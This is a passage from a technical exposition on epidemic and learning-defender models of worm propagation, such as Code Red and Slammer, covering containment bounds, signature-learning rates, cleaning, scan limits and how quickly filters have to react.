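The fraction in brackets is the chance that the next change on the grid gains the attacker a machine and the defender nothing. To gain far more than L* machines during the delay, the attacker needs a long run of such moves at one or more levels, and the probability of a run falls exponentially with its length. The attacker's chance of winning is therefore at most the chance of more than k* successes during the delay plus the chance of making up the remaining k − k* successes afterwards.

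If the later learning satisfies the earlier guarantee, the containment level is at most of order L* + log T. Each additional sample of delay lets the attacker take machines at the full undefended rate, but once learning starts, the attacker has to double its time to gain a fixed number of extra machines.

"Of order L*" also leaves out the ratio p/σ, and the theorem's bound is too loose to reflect that ratio when it is small. With p = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and a delay of 100, k* must be about 385 before the formula puts the attacker's chance of exceeding it at 1 per cent, although the average number of successes is 20. With Code Red's p and a 5 per cent sampling probability, the attacker compromises fewer than two machines on average even during a delay of 1,000 samples, but the theorem cannot give a bound below 1,001 because it only covers values of k* larger than the delay. By contrast, an attacker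 who gains ten successes for every sample leaked would compromise 1,000 machines during a delay of 100.

A low sampling probability therefore helps the attacker in two ways. It lengthens the delay, measured in moves, and increases the defender's loss per sample, whether or not learning has started.

### The capacity region

A defender may want to trade off three quantities in these bounds: the attacker's time, the acceptable risk and the number of successes that counts as a loss. Maleki and colleagues had summarised a moving target defence by a single number, its "security capacity" c. An attacker with 2^t time steps has at most a 2^(−s) chance of winning, for every s and t that add up to c. The server hiding among 256 addresses has a capacity of 8, so the attacker's chance of winning is at most one in 16 over 16 steps and one in 64 over four steps.

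In that game, doubling the time doubles the bound on the attacker's chance. In the learning game the exchange rate can differ, and k has to be part of it. Valizadeh and van Dijk therefore define a capacity region, the set of all combinations of s and t for which a given k is safe. Its general form is

sδ + tμ ≤ k + ξ,

where δ, μ and ξ are constants that depend on p, σ and the learning rate. Whenever the inequality holds, an attacker with at most 2^t moves reaches k successes with probability at most 2^(−s). A learning rate may need more than one inequality of this kind, and then all of them have to hold.

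For the inverse-square defender in the worked example, with d = 4, the theorem yields

k ≥ 0.76s + 2.27t + 2.9,

along with a condition on t that is always weaker. Each halving of the risk costs the defender 0.76 machines, in the sense that the guarantee then applies only to a loss that much larger. Each doubling of the attacker's time costs 2.27. With 10,000 moves, t is 13.3, and reducing the risk to one in a million (s = 20) requires k = 49. Setting s = 1 corresponds to a probability of one half and gives an upper bound on the containment level, which is again 34.

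Valizadeh and van Dijk value this form partly because it lets them add the bounds for several exploits used at once. For a single exploit, it only restates the theorem, so it is just as loose and requires the same conditions.

### Computing the bound

The containment levels above came from loose bounds. For a specific learning rate, a computer can get much closer to the true probability. Valizadeh and van Dijk give an exact formula for w, but it is too slow to evaluate because it sums over every possible path, including all the pauses when neither side advances. Their practical method leaves out the pauses, as the proof does.

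Without pauses, only one quantity matters at each level: the chance that the next change on the grid includes a success for the attacker. For a constant p this is

r(l) = p(1 − f(l)) / [σ + (1 − σ)(p + h)(1 − f(l))].

The program fills in a table with a column for each number of successes and a row for each number of samples. An entry is the probability that the attack passes through that state. The attack can arrive there in three ways, so the program calculates each entry from three earlier ones:

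- from one success fewer and the same number of samples, with probability (1 − σ)r(l)
- from one success fewer and one sample fewer, with probability σr(l − 1)
- from the same number of successes and one sample fewer, with probability 1 − r(l − 1)

At the end, the program adds up the chances of stepping from k − 1 successes to k. The method is dynamic programming, which saves work by storing intermediate results instead of following each path separately. The work is proportional to k × T, so 20 successes and 10,000 moves require about 200,000 table entries.

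The result is an upper bound on w. Valizadeh and van Dijk also prove a lower bound, which uses the same program with a smaller budget, and they describe the pair as tight. The two budgets can differ greatly: for 20 successes, 10,000 moves, σ = 0.5 and an allowed error of 1 per cent, the lower bound uses the table for only about 25 moves. This 400-fold gap matters little when the attacker's progress grows like log T, but a good deal when it grows like a power of T.

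Their plots for T = 10,000 show a containment level of at most 20 for exponents of 0.9 or more. The exponent describes how the composite ratio r(l), which they set equal to (l + 1)^(−a), falls, not how the miss probability falls, so the plots don't show that a defender whose miss probability falls like 1/l^0.9 is safe. The ratio starts at 1, which for a defender with no knowledge is possible only if there are no honeypots and every unfiltered move succeeds (p = 1). Against such a strong attacker, keeping r(l) on that curve requires a miss probability of about σ(l + 1)^(−a) once l is large. With σ = 0.5, the plotted defender misses half as often as the exponent alone suggests.

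The 10,000-sample budget also makes an exponent below 1 look better for the defender than it is. For σ = 0.5 and a = 0.9, adding up the attacker's gains level by level gives an average of about 17 successes over 10,000 samples, in line with the plotted result. The average rises to about 32 after a million samples and exceeds 70 after a billion. The plotted curve has no sharp change at 0.9 or at 1 because 10,000 samples are too few to distinguish a slowly diverging sum from a convergent one.

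Another plot does apply the exponent to the miss probability. It compares p = 0.1 with p = 1 at σ = 0.5, for exponents of 0.6 and 1. Summing the misses over 10,000 samples gives the attacker an average total of 19.5 successes at p = 0.1 and 195 at p = 1 against the slower learner (exponent 0.6), and 2 and 19.6 against the faster one. An attacker who gets ten times better at finding targets therefore gains about as much over this period as one who finds an exploit that lowers the defender's exponent from 1 to 0.6.

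### The Code Red bound

The same program lies behind the Code Red estimate of 130 machines in a month at a probability of 2^(−128). For budgets from 256 to 16,384 moves, Valizadeh and van Dijk computed how many successes it takes to push the bound on w down to roughly that level. The answer rises from 25.6 to 54.2. The increase per doubling of the budget peaks at 5.13 and then declines to 4.78, the rate they use for the extrapolation:

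k = 54.22 + 4.78 × (log2 T − 14).

The stated budget for the month is one machine's 7.58 million scans, and log2 of that is 22.85. With that value, the formula gives 97 machines, not 130.

The formula gives the published figure if all the infected machines scan at once, as in the paper's general rule for converting clock time into moves. With 130 machines, the budget is 985 million moves, its base-2 logarithm is 29.88, and the formula gives 130.1. This assumption favours the attacker because it counts 130 machines as scanning from the first minute, when only one really is.

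The result is an extrapolation across almost 16 doublings, but it can be checked independently. Successes are rare and nearly independent, so their number should closely follow a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counting rare events, with an average equal to the sum of misses. At 16,384 moves, this method comes within one machine of the computed value. For the full budget of 985 million moves, it gives about 109 machines at the same probability, so the straight-line extension is conservative.

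The average outcome is far below either figure. With the classifier catching only one packet in 20, the expected number of new infections over the month is about 18. Valizadeh and van Dijk's example uses a learning rate with an exponent of exactly 1, so their inverse-square theorem does not cover it and the expected total never stops growing. The growth is very slow, however, and doubling the time adds only about one infection. The slowing constant, set here at 1,000 samples, has a much larger effect, and doubling it nearly doubles the total. If it were 100,000 samples, the same number of scans would produce about 1,000 infections.

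## Epidemic models of malware and what they hold fixed

The Code Red bound assumes a filter that learns. Without one, the same worm would infect almost every vulnerable machine within a day. Since the early 1990s, researchers have modelled such outbreaks with epidemiologists' equations for human disease. Later versions add cleaning, patching and network congestion, but most leave out what the defender learns during the attack.

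### Susceptible and infectious machines

The simplest epidemic model puts every vulnerable machine in one of two groups. Infectious machines carry the worm and scan for others, and susceptible machines have not caught it yet. A machine that becomes infectious stays so. If K of N addresses belong to vulnerable machines, i of those machines are infectious, and each sends η scans an hour, then

di/dt = η × i × (K − i)/N.

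The left side is the number of new infections per hour. On the right, η × i is the number of scans that all the infectious machines send in an hour, and (K − i)/N is the chance that a scan reaches a machine that is still susceptible. At the start, this chance is almost exactly K/N, the success probability p of the learning-defender model. The outbreak therefore begins by growing exponentially at the rate r = ηK/N. It slows as more scans hit machines that already have the worm. Starting from one infected machine, the solution is the S-shaped logistic curve

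i(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt)).

The Code Red figures that Valizadeh and van Dijk use come from Rohloff and Başar's *Deterministic and Stochastic Models for the Detection of Random Constant Scanning Worms*. With 350,000 vulnerable machines, 2^32 addresses and 10,188 scans an hour, the growth rate r is 0.83 per hour, so the number of infected machines doubles every 50 minutes at first. The worm infects 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines in 9.8 hours, half in 15.4 hours and 99 per cent in 20.9 hours.

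That timetable is an average, and an outbreak that starts from one machine can easily run hours ahead of or behind it. Rohloff and Başar treated each infection as a random event and found that simulated outbreaks followed nearly the same curve, shifted in time. Their variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 hours for the time to reach half the machines. Nearly all of this variation comes from the random timing of the first few infections. If the worm starts on ten machines, the standard deviation falls to about 23 minutes.

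Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, concluded that chance hardly matters, because 100 simulated outbreaks never differed by more than 0.227 per cent of the population. But they started with ten infected machines and, early in the outbreak, made every machine wait the same time between finding one web server and the next, which removes most of the chance from the search.

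### How fast Code Red really spread

The real worm's growth rate was about twice 0.83 per hour. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the logistic curve to the hourly number of scans that reached one site on 19 July 2001 and got 1.8 per hour, a doubling time of 23 minutes. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, counted infected addresses from a much larger block of unused address space and got 1.6 per hour, a doubling time of 26 minutes. Their count passed 359,000 in less than 14 hours, by which time the curve with r = 0.83 has reached less than half of the machines.

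The scan rate is the most likely source of the error. Moore and colleagues observed about 11 probes per second from each infected machine, nearly four times the 10,188 per hour in the standard example. With that figure, the equation gives a growth rate of 3.2 per hour, which is far too fast. The worm's design suggests a scan rate between the two. According to Zou and colleagues, each copy ran 99 scanning threads, and each thread waited up to 21 seconds for an answer before moving on. If no address answered, each copy would try 4.7 new addresses per second, which gives a growth rate of 1.4 per hour. Some of the 11 probes may have been repeat attempts to reach the same address.

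The wrong scan rate makes the forecast late but doesn't change the final number of victims, because in this model every vulnerable machine is eventually infected.

With a growth rate fitted to the data, the equation describes the first part of the outbreak well. Moore and colleagues found exponential growth from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC and a peak of about 2,000 new infections a minute. A logistic curve with their fitted values peaks at a similar rate, 2,400 a minute. Their main monitor lost its data at 16:30, close to the peak, so they could not tell how long the peak lasted.

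When the worm became active again on 1 August, Staniford and colleagues fitted a growth rate of only 0.7. The worm's code had not changed, so they inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had dropped to a little less than 40 per cent of its earlier level. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, or 77 per cent of the July total. The two estimates are hard to reconcile because a fitted growth rate also depends on the scan rate, and a count of addresses includes some machines twice if their address changes. Both point to widespread patching in the eleven days between, but they differ by about a factor of two on how many machines were still vulnerable.

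The equation can also be tested on a faster worm, Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003. A single packet was enough to infect a machine, so the worm never had to wait for a reply. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives an early average of about 4,000 scans a second per machine and a total of at least 75,000 infected machines. With these two figures, the equation gives a doubling time of 9.9 seconds.

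The model fitted Slammer "extremely well" for about three minutes, until the worm filled the network links it was using and its total scan rate abruptly levelled off at some 55 million scans a second. Spread over 75,000 machines, this is only about 730 scans a second each, less than a fifth of the early average. The equation's assumption of a constant scan rate per machine therefore no longer held.

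### Removing infected machines

In 1927 William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published a model of disease with a third group, people who have recovered or died and can no longer infect anyone. For a worm, this group consists of machines that somebody has cleaned and patched, or disconnected. If s machines are still susceptible and the defenders remove infectious machines at a rate γ, the equation becomes

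di/dt = η × i × s/N − γ × i.

The average infected machine then stays infectious for 1/γ hours. During that time it infects r/γ others, as long as nearly all the vulnerable machines are still susceptible. Epidemiologists call r/γ the reproduction number, R0. If R0 is below 1, each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out.

For r = 0.83, R0 falls below 1 only if the defenders remove infected machines within 1.2 hours on average. Near that limit, small delays are expensive:

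| Average time to removal | R0 | Vulnerable machines infected in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.83 | about 6 machines |
| 1.5 hours | 1.25 | 37 per cent |
| 2 hours | 1.66 | 67 per cent |
| 4 hours | 3.32 | 96 per cent |

The first row gives the average result for an outbreak that starts from one machine. The other rows apply to outbreaks that do not die out by chance in the first few infections. With the growth rates researchers measured, the limit is 33 to 37 minutes for Code Red, instead of 1.2 hours, and about 12 seconds for Slammer.

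Removals on 19 July were far slower. Zou and colleagues used counts by Moore and colleagues to estimate that more than 150,000 of the 350,000 infected machines had stopped scanning before midnight UTC. Since half of the infections had occurred by about 16:00, this suggests an average of very roughly 14 hours to removal, or an R0 above 20.

Even that estimate overstates the defenders' success, because some machines that stopped spreading the worm were still vulnerable. Code Red existed only in a computer's memory, so a restart removed it but left the flaw in place. Moore and colleagues write that the worm infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch. A model in which cleaned machines return directly to the susceptible group has the same threshold of R0 = 1, but above that threshold the infection persists instead of dying out.

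### Rates that depend on the outbreak

On 19 July, the number of scans fell steadily from 20:00 UTC until midnight, when the worm stopped spreading by design. Neither equation explains this decline. In the two-group model, the number of infectious machines can never fall. The Kermack and McKendrick model allows a fall, but it removes only infectious machines, and the owners of susceptible machines were patching too.

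Zou and colleagues proposed the "two-factor" model to account for the decline. The first factor is human countermeasures. Defenders remove infectious machines at a constant rate, as before, but they also patch susceptible ones. The model assumes that people begin to protect themselves as they hear about the worm, so it makes the patching rate proportional to the number of machines still susceptible multiplied by the number infected so far. The second factor is congestion. Code Red's scans overloaded some routers, which slowed the worm, so the model multiplies the infection rate by (1 − i/K)^3. When half of the vulnerable machines are infectious, each one spreads the worm at an eighth of its original speed.

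With suitable parameters, the number of infectious machines in the two-factor model rises and then falls much as the observed number of scanning addresses did. Staniford and colleagues had concluded that Code Red was close to saturation by about 19:00, but in the model about 60 per cent of vulnerable machines had been infected by then.

The 60 per cent figure is less reliable than the shape of the curve. Zou and colleagues chose the parameters to match the data and acknowledge that they could not determine them beforehand. They also set the number of vulnerable machines at one million, so 60 per cent means 600,000 infections by 19:00, whereas Moore and colleagues counted some 359,000 in the whole day. The model therefore fits the timing of the rise and fall, but not the number of machines. The fit also can't show how much patching and congestion each contributed to the slowdown, since both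 slow the spread. Slammer later gave direct evidence that a worm can slow its own spread by congesting the network.

All these models predict the same exponential growth in the early phase, when the data are best. A good fit to this phase confirms that the worm picked addresses at random but gives very little information about how the defenders responded.

### Rates that follow the clock

Many people turn their computers off at night, and a computer that is off can neither spread a worm nor catch one. Dagon, Zou and Lee (2006), in *Modeling Botnet Propagation Using Time Zones*, saw this pattern in about 50 botnets they observed over six months. Each botnet's machines found their controller by looking up a domain name. With help from the companies that managed those names, the researchers redirected the machines to their own server and counted them as they connected. The largest botnet had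 about 350,000 machines, and its traffic rose and fell with the time of day in each region.

Their model adds a function α(t), which repeats every 24 hours and gives the fraction of vulnerable computers in a time zone that are on at time t. New infections are proportional to α(t)^2, because the scanning machine and its target must both be on, while removals are proportional to α(t). If half of the computers are off at night, new infections fall to a quarter of their full rate and removals to a half. The reproduction number at that hour is therefore half what it would be with every machine on. For a worm that crosses borders, the model has one equation for each time zone, with terms for infections that arrive from the others.

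The time of release therefore matters, because a worm that starts in the morning in the region with most of its targets can overtake one that started hours earlier elsewhere. Dagon and colleagues wanted the model to help defenders decide which of several outbreaks to deal with first, which became useful once antivirus companies could respond within hours. They assume, however, that an infection does not change when people switch their computers on and off, so α(t) is the same each day regardless of what the worm has done.

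### A fixed limit on scans

Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, showed that a defender can contain a randomly scanning worm without learning anything about it. Their model is a branching process, which follows an outbreak by generations. The first infected machine is generation zero, the machines it infects directly are generation one, and so on. If the network allows each machine to contact at most M different addresses, an infected machine infects M × p others on average, where p is again the chance that a scan finds a vulnerable machine. If M × p is no more than 1, the worm is certain to die out.

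This is the reproduction number again, counted in scans instead of hours. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, the limit for Code Red is 11,930 addresses. For Slammer, with an assumed 120,000 vulnerable machines, it is 35,791. At 10,188 scans an hour, a Code Red machine would reach its limit in just under 1.2 hours, which matches the deadline for removing it. But a limit on scans works at any speed, because a worm that scans once a minute reaches the same limit after about eight days and will have infected no more machines than the faster one.

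The defender needs to stay well below the threshold. The average number of machines infected is the number at the start divided by 1 − Mp. Starting from ten machines, a limit of 10,000 addresses gives about 60 infections, while a limit of 11,800 gives about 900, though the worm dies out in both cases. Sellke and colleagues also derived the full probability distribution and checked it against 1,000 simulated outbreaks. With ten machines infected at the start, Code Red stays within these totals with probability 0.95:

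| Limit on addresses per machine | Total infections |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 150 |
| 7,500 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 27 |

A limit is practical only if legitimate users rarely reach it. A 30-day record of connections from 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory shows that 97 per cent of the machines contacted fewer than 100 addresses and the busiest contacted about 4,000. A monthly limit of 5,000 addresses would have stopped none of them. But the record dates from 1993, so it is weak evidence about later networks.

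Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that the worm scans the whole internet evenly. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that appeared in August 2001, sent three-eighths of its probes, or 1,875 out of 5,000, to the 65,536 addresses nearest its own. If more than about 35 of those addresses belong to vulnerable machines, each infected machine infects more than one neighbour on average, and the worm can spread through the neighbourhood despite the limit.

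The second concerns what happens to a machine that reaches the limit. Sellke and colleagues would take it off the network, check it thoroughly, and return it with its count reset to zero. They present this as containment that doesn't require detecting the worm, which is true of the counting, but the check still has to find the infection. If the worm exploits an unknown flaw and the check misses it, the machine returns still infected with its count at zero, and the guarantee no longer holds. Someone therefore still has to learn to recognise the worm, though with much more time to do it.

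The limit must also apply to nearly every vulnerable machine. If one in 20 has no limit, those machines can keep the outbreak going by infecting one another, and the number infected among them doubles at least every 17 hours at Code Red's standard scan rate.

### What "static" means

Valizadeh and van Dijk call all these earlier models static. They object that the models do not explain where their removal rates come from and leave out the abilities and choices of the attacker and defender. The rates do change in the two-factor and time-zone models, so "static" fits better if it means that the rates do not respond to what the defender has observed. The models differ in what, if anything, makes their rates change.

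| Model | What changes during the outbreak | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, with or without removal | No rate | None |
| Scan limit | No rate; each machine has the same allowance | None |
| Time zones | Share of computers switched on | The clock |
| Two-factor | Speed of infection and patching | Number of infected machines |
| Quarantine after an alarm | Which machines are isolated | Alarms from a detector |
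| Learning defender | Chance that a scan gets through | Samples collected |

The two-factor model is the hardest to distinguish from the learning-defender model because its defence also responds to the attack. Its patching rate rises with the total number of infections, which Zou and colleagues attribute to people's growing awareness of the worm. Like the count of samples, this total never goes down. But the two-factor model has no quantity for evidence. Suppose two worms infect machines equally fast, but one leaves a tenth as many traces. In the two-factor model, people patch their machines equally fast against both. In the learning-defender model, the defender gets a tenth as many samples per scan from the quieter worm, so that worm infects about ten times as many machines by the time the defender holds a given number of samples.

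Quarantine responds to observation. In a scheme that Zou, Gong and Towsley proposed in 2003, a detector isolates any machine that raises an alarm, then releases it automatically after a short time to limit the harm from false alarms. According to Sellke and colleagues, the scheme slows a worm but cannot guarantee containment. The defence isn't static in the narrower sense, but the defender doesn't learn, because the detector doesn't improve as alarms accumulate.

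Some epidemic models include the players' choices, so the charge that such models leave them out is too broad. *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense*, a survey by a NATO research team (Lange, Kott and colleagues, 2017), lists epidemiological models and game-theoretic wargaming under separate headings, but some researchers had already combined the two. In 2009, Omic, Orda and Van Mieghem published an epidemic model in which each computer's owner chooses how fast to clean it, weighing the cost against the risk of infection. Khouzani, Sarkar and Altman went further in 2012 with a game in which the malware and the network both adjust their rates as the outbreak develops.

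A rate that a player chooses may still be static in the narrower sense. In the 2009 model, each owner chooses one cleaning rate and keeps it. When the rates vary over time but both sides know the equations and the model has no randomness, each side can work out its best plan before the first infection and would learn nothing new from observing the outbreak. The learning defender starts without a signature and has to get the evidence for one from the attack itself.

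## The same outbreak with and without a learning defender

Valizadeh and van Dijk change the susceptible-infectious model in two ways to account for the defender's learning. They multiply the rate of new infections by the miss probability, because a scan that reaches a vulnerable machine infects it only if the packet gets past the filter. They also add a second equation that counts the samples. If f is zero throughout, the filter does nothing and the model reduces to the ordinary epidemic. Any difference between the two versions for the same worm is therefore due to the defender's learning.

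### The learning-based propagation model

If there are i infected machines and each sends η scans an hour, the model is

di/dt = r × i × (1 − f(l))

dl/dt = σ × η × i

Here r = ηK/N is the growth rate of the undefended outbreak, 0.83 per hour for the standard Code Red figures. In the second equation, η × i is the number of scans per hour, of which the defender captures a fraction σ. The outbreak starts with one infected machine and no samples. As in the Markov model, p stays constant, so the first equation leaves out the factor (K − i)/K, which accounts for vulnerable machines that are already infected.

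Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

di/dl = (K/(σN)) × (1 − f(l))

The right side is the number of machines the defender loses per sample. Since K/N is the success probability p, this equals the Markov model's ratio p/σ times the miss probability. Integrating it over all the samples gives the sum of misses again. For Code Red with σ = 0.001, the defender at first loses one machine for every 12 samples.

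The total does not depend on the scan rate η because infections and samples both increase in proportion to it, so here too a faster worm only reaches the same total sooner.

With the learning curve 1 − f(l) = (A/(A + l))^a, the integral for any exponent other than 1 is

i = 1 + [AK/((a − 1)σN)] × [1 − (1 + l/A)^(1 − a)]

If a is greater than 1, the last bracket starts at 0 and approaches 1 without ever reaching it. Therefore

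i ≤ 1 + AK/((a − 1)σN)

however long the outbreak lasts. This ceiling is the main theorem of the propagation paper. It depends on A and σ only through their ratio, so a defender who needs ten times as many samples but captures ten times as large a share of the packets loses the same number of machines.

If a equals 1, the integral is a logarithm:

i = 1 + [AK/(σN)] × ln(1 + l/A)

The number of machines has no upper limit in this case, but once l is well above A, each doubling of the samples adds only a fixed number.

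For exponents below 1, Valizadeh and van Dijk prove that infections grow at least as fast as t^(1 − a). This bound understates the growth because the proof counts only the samples that one infected machine would supply, and a growing botnet supplies many more. Once l is large, the number of infections i is proportional to l^(1 − a). Samples arrive in proportion to i, so dl/dt is also proportional to l^(1 − a), which makes l grow like t^(1/a). Infections therefore grow like t^((1 − a)/a) until vulnerable machines run short.

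With a = 0.5, infections therefore rise in proportion to t, while the published bound guarantees only the square root of t. Valizadeh and van Dijk mention that substituting their bound back into the equation would improve the bound. For a = 0.5, repeating this raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.875, and towards 1, which agrees with the direct solution. The Markov model gave T^(1 − a) for the same defender, but T there counts moves, and a larger botnet makes more moves per hour.

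### Code Red in both versions

The table shows solutions to these equations for Code Red with A = 1,000 and σ = 0.001, the values in the propagation paper's main example. The first two rows account for the decline in the number of vulnerable machines, which makes no visible difference in the other rows.

| Defender | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 week | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 4,000 | 349,700 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
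| a = 0.5 | 390 | 2,000 | 20,200 | 79,000 |
| a = 1 | 155 | 304 | 537 | 682 |
| a = 2 | 62 | 77 | 82 | 82 |
| a = 3 | 37 | 41 | 42 | 42 |

Learning hardly matters for the first few hours. The undefended worm reaches ten machines after 2.8 hours, and the worm facing the a = 2 defender does so after 3.0 hours. By then the defender has about 124 samples and blocks only a fifth of the scans. At 6.3 hours, however, the defender has nearly 1,000 samples and has lost 41 machines, about half of the number it will eventually lose, while the undefended worm has infected about 190 machines and is still doubling every 50 minutes.

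Valizadeh and van Dijk report that their numerical solution levels off at 79.99 machines for a = 2 and 41.77 for a = 3. The theorem's ceilings are 82.5 and 41.7. For a = 2, the exact solution passes 80 after about 47 hours and keeps rising slowly, so 79.99 is not its final value. The figure for a = 3 is very slightly above its ceiling, presumably because of a small numerical error. The ceiling depends strongly on the other two parameters, A and σ. With a = 2, raising A to 10,000 lifts it to 816 machines, and raising σ to 0.01 instead lowers it to nine.

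The 100 outbreaks simulated to test the assumption of a constant p used the a = 2 settings, and their average stayed close to the numerical solution. The smooth equations therefore describe the average outbreak well, even though they allow fractions of a machine. The average does not show how much individual outbreaks vary.

The Markov model gives an estimate of that variation. The attacker's successes between one sample and the next are rare and independent, so the final number should be close to a Poisson count with a standard deviation of about nine machines. This is surprisingly little for an outbreak that starts from a single machine. As in an ordinary epidemic, early luck can shift the whole curve by hours, but the defender gets samples sooner from a worm that spreads quickly in its first hour, so luck has little effect on the total.

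### Slowing down without stopping

The Markov paper contains an earlier Code Red run with a = 1, A = 10,000 and σ = 0.01. Valizadeh and van Dijk report that the attacker held fewer than 350 machines on average and was "almost contained", while the undefended worm took all 350,000 in less than 30 hours. Since only the ratio of A to σ matters, this is the same outbreak as the a = 1 row of the table. In the solution, the attacker holds about 336 machines at 30 hours, passes 350 at 33 hours, and reaches 537 after a week and about 910 after a year.

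At a = 1 the curve flattens, but the sum of misses never converges, so infections have no ceiling. This makes no practical difference at these settings, because the worm would need about 15 trillion years to infect 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines. A defender with a = 1.1 does have a ceiling, but it is 816 machines, more than the a = 1 defender loses in a month. The propagation paper's conclusion that a signature generator "must" have an exponent above 1 applies to unlimited time. For an outbreak lasting weeks, A/σ can matter more than whether the exponent is above 1.

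A filter that stops improving only slows the worm. Suppose that from the first hour onward it misses 5 per cent of the worm's packets, a rate that Valizadeh and van Dijk cite for the signature generator Hamsa after 100 to 500 samples. The growth rate falls from 0.83 to 0.0415 per hour, so the worm follows the same S-shaped curve 20 times more slowly. It reaches half of the vulnerable machines after about 13 days instead of 15.4 hours, and eventually infects the rest.

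### Filtering and cleaning together

People can clean many machines in thirteen days. The learning model omits cleaning because it covers only the early part of an outbreak, but a filter that slows the worm also gives administrators more time to do so.

If defenders remove infected machines at a rate γ, the model becomes

di/dt = r × i × (1 − f(l)) − γ × i

and the number of infected machines falls as soon as r(1 − f(l)) is less than γ. A filter stuck at 5 per cent then contains Code Red if the average infected machine stays infected for less than 24 hours, compared with 1.2 hours when there is no filter. At the growth rates of 1.6 to 1.8 per hour that researchers measured in the real outbreak, the limit is 11 to 12.5 hours. Removal on 19 July 2001 took very roughly 14 hours on average, so that filter would have come close to containing the worm without quite succeeding.

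Cleaning infected machines helps slow learners even more. With the standard growth rate and machines cleaned after an average of 14 hours, the outbreak starts to shrink once the filter misses fewer than 8.6 per cent of the worm's packets. The a = 0.5 defender reaches that rate after about 134,000 samples, when about 800 machines are infected. The outbreak ends after infecting about 3,500 machines in total, 1 per cent of those vulnerable. Without cleaning, the worm eventually infects every vulnerable machine against the same defender.

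The requirement that a exceed 1 thus applies only if nobody removes infected machines. With steady removal, any defender whose miss probability goes to zero eventually stops the worm, and the learning rate determines how many machines the worm infects before then.

### When signatures arrive late

So far we have assumed that each sample immediately improves every filter. If a new signature instead takes D hours to reach the filters, the filters at time t use only the samples collected by time t − D, and the worm spreads unhindered for the first D hours. In that time, one infected machine becomes e^(rD) machines.

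The theorem's ceiling survives, but it grows by as much as the same factor. Samples arrive in proportion to the number of machines infected D hours ago, while new infections depend on the number infected now. The second number can be at most e^(rD) times the first, so each sample can cost the defender up to e^(rD) times as many machines as before. For a greater than 1, the final number is therefore at most e^(rD) times the old ceiling. The actual totals are lower because the worm's growth slows as the filter improves. For Code Red with a = 2, A = 1,000 and σ = 0.001, they are approximately:

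| Lag before signatures take effect | Infected when filtering begins | Infected in the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 82 |
| 1 hour | 2 | 120 |
| 5 hours | 64 | 2,100 |
| 10 hours | 4,000 | 96,500 |

The defender can tolerate a lag of one hour against this worm, but a lag of ten hours lets the worm infect more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. The first signature doesn't stop the outbreak, because the earliest signatures are based on few samples and miss most packets. After a lag of five hours, the number of infected machines still grows about 33-fold before it levels off at 2,100.

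Scanning speed matters here too, because the totals depend on the product of the growth rate r and the lag D. A worm that spreads twice as fast does the same damage after half the lag. At the growth rates measured in 2001, about twice the standard value of 0.83, the last row of the table would apply to a lag of roughly five hours.

Slammer shows how misleading the version without a lag can be. It had 75,000 victims, fewer than Code Red, so with the same A, σ and a, the theorem gives a ceiling of about 18 machines, and Slammer appears easier to contain. But Slammer grows as much in about 100 seconds as Code Red does in ten hours. At the early doubling time of 8.5 seconds that Moore and colleagues reported, a lag of one minute allows about 130 infections before filtering starts, and a lag of two minutes allows almost 18,000.

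The defenders in 2003 had very little to learn. Slammer's packets were easy to recognise and went to a port (a numbered channel on the receiving machine) that few essential services used. Many sites blocked that port within an hour, but the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that the filtering relieved congested networks but did not limit the spread. In the model's terms, A was tiny and the finished signature was nearly perfect, but D was far too long.

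### How quickly filters have to react

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues made reaction time central to their analysis, defining it as the time needed to detect a worm, pass the information on and switch on the defence. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes a second from each infected one. They judged each defence by the 95th percentile of the number of machines infected after 24 hours, across at least 100 simulated outbreaks, so it had to work in all but the worst 5 per cent.

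Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected. Content filtering blocks packets that match a signature, whatever machine sends them. In an idealised comparison with every machine protected, blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes to keep infections below 1 per cent, while content filtering had to react within two hours.

Blacklisting and content filtering differ in what the defender learns from each detection. A blacklist entry stops one machine but doesn't help detect the next, so blacklisting works like removing each infected machine after a fixed time. The simulated worm's growth rate was about 3 per hour, so one machine infected one other in 20 minutes on average. The blacklisting limit is therefore the threshold at which the reproduction number equals 1. Content filtering uses a signature that works against every copy of the worm, so in these simulations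 it amounts to a learning defender whose detection probability jumps from 0 to 1 after the reaction time.

That jump depends on the worm's payload staying the same. Moore and colleagues point out that if a polymorphic worm needed a separate signature for each infected machine, content filtering would do no better than blacklisting. The learning function f(l) covers the range between those extremes, where each signature helps against some of the later packets. Their study also includes the delay that the learning model leaves out.

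Their time limits need to be lengthened for the standard Code Red example, whose growth rate is only 0.83 per hour. A two-hour limit becomes a little over seven hours at that rate, and about three and a half hours at the growth rates measured in the real outbreak.

Defenders have proportionally less time to react to faster worms. To keep infections below 10 per cent against a worm sending 100 probes a second, content filtering had to start within 18 minutes and blacklisting within three. At 1,000 probes a second, content filtering had to start within about two minutes. Slammer sent about 4,000 scans a second but had fewer targets, so it was equivalent to a worm sending about 830 probes a second in these simulations. Its defenders would also have had to react within about two minutes.

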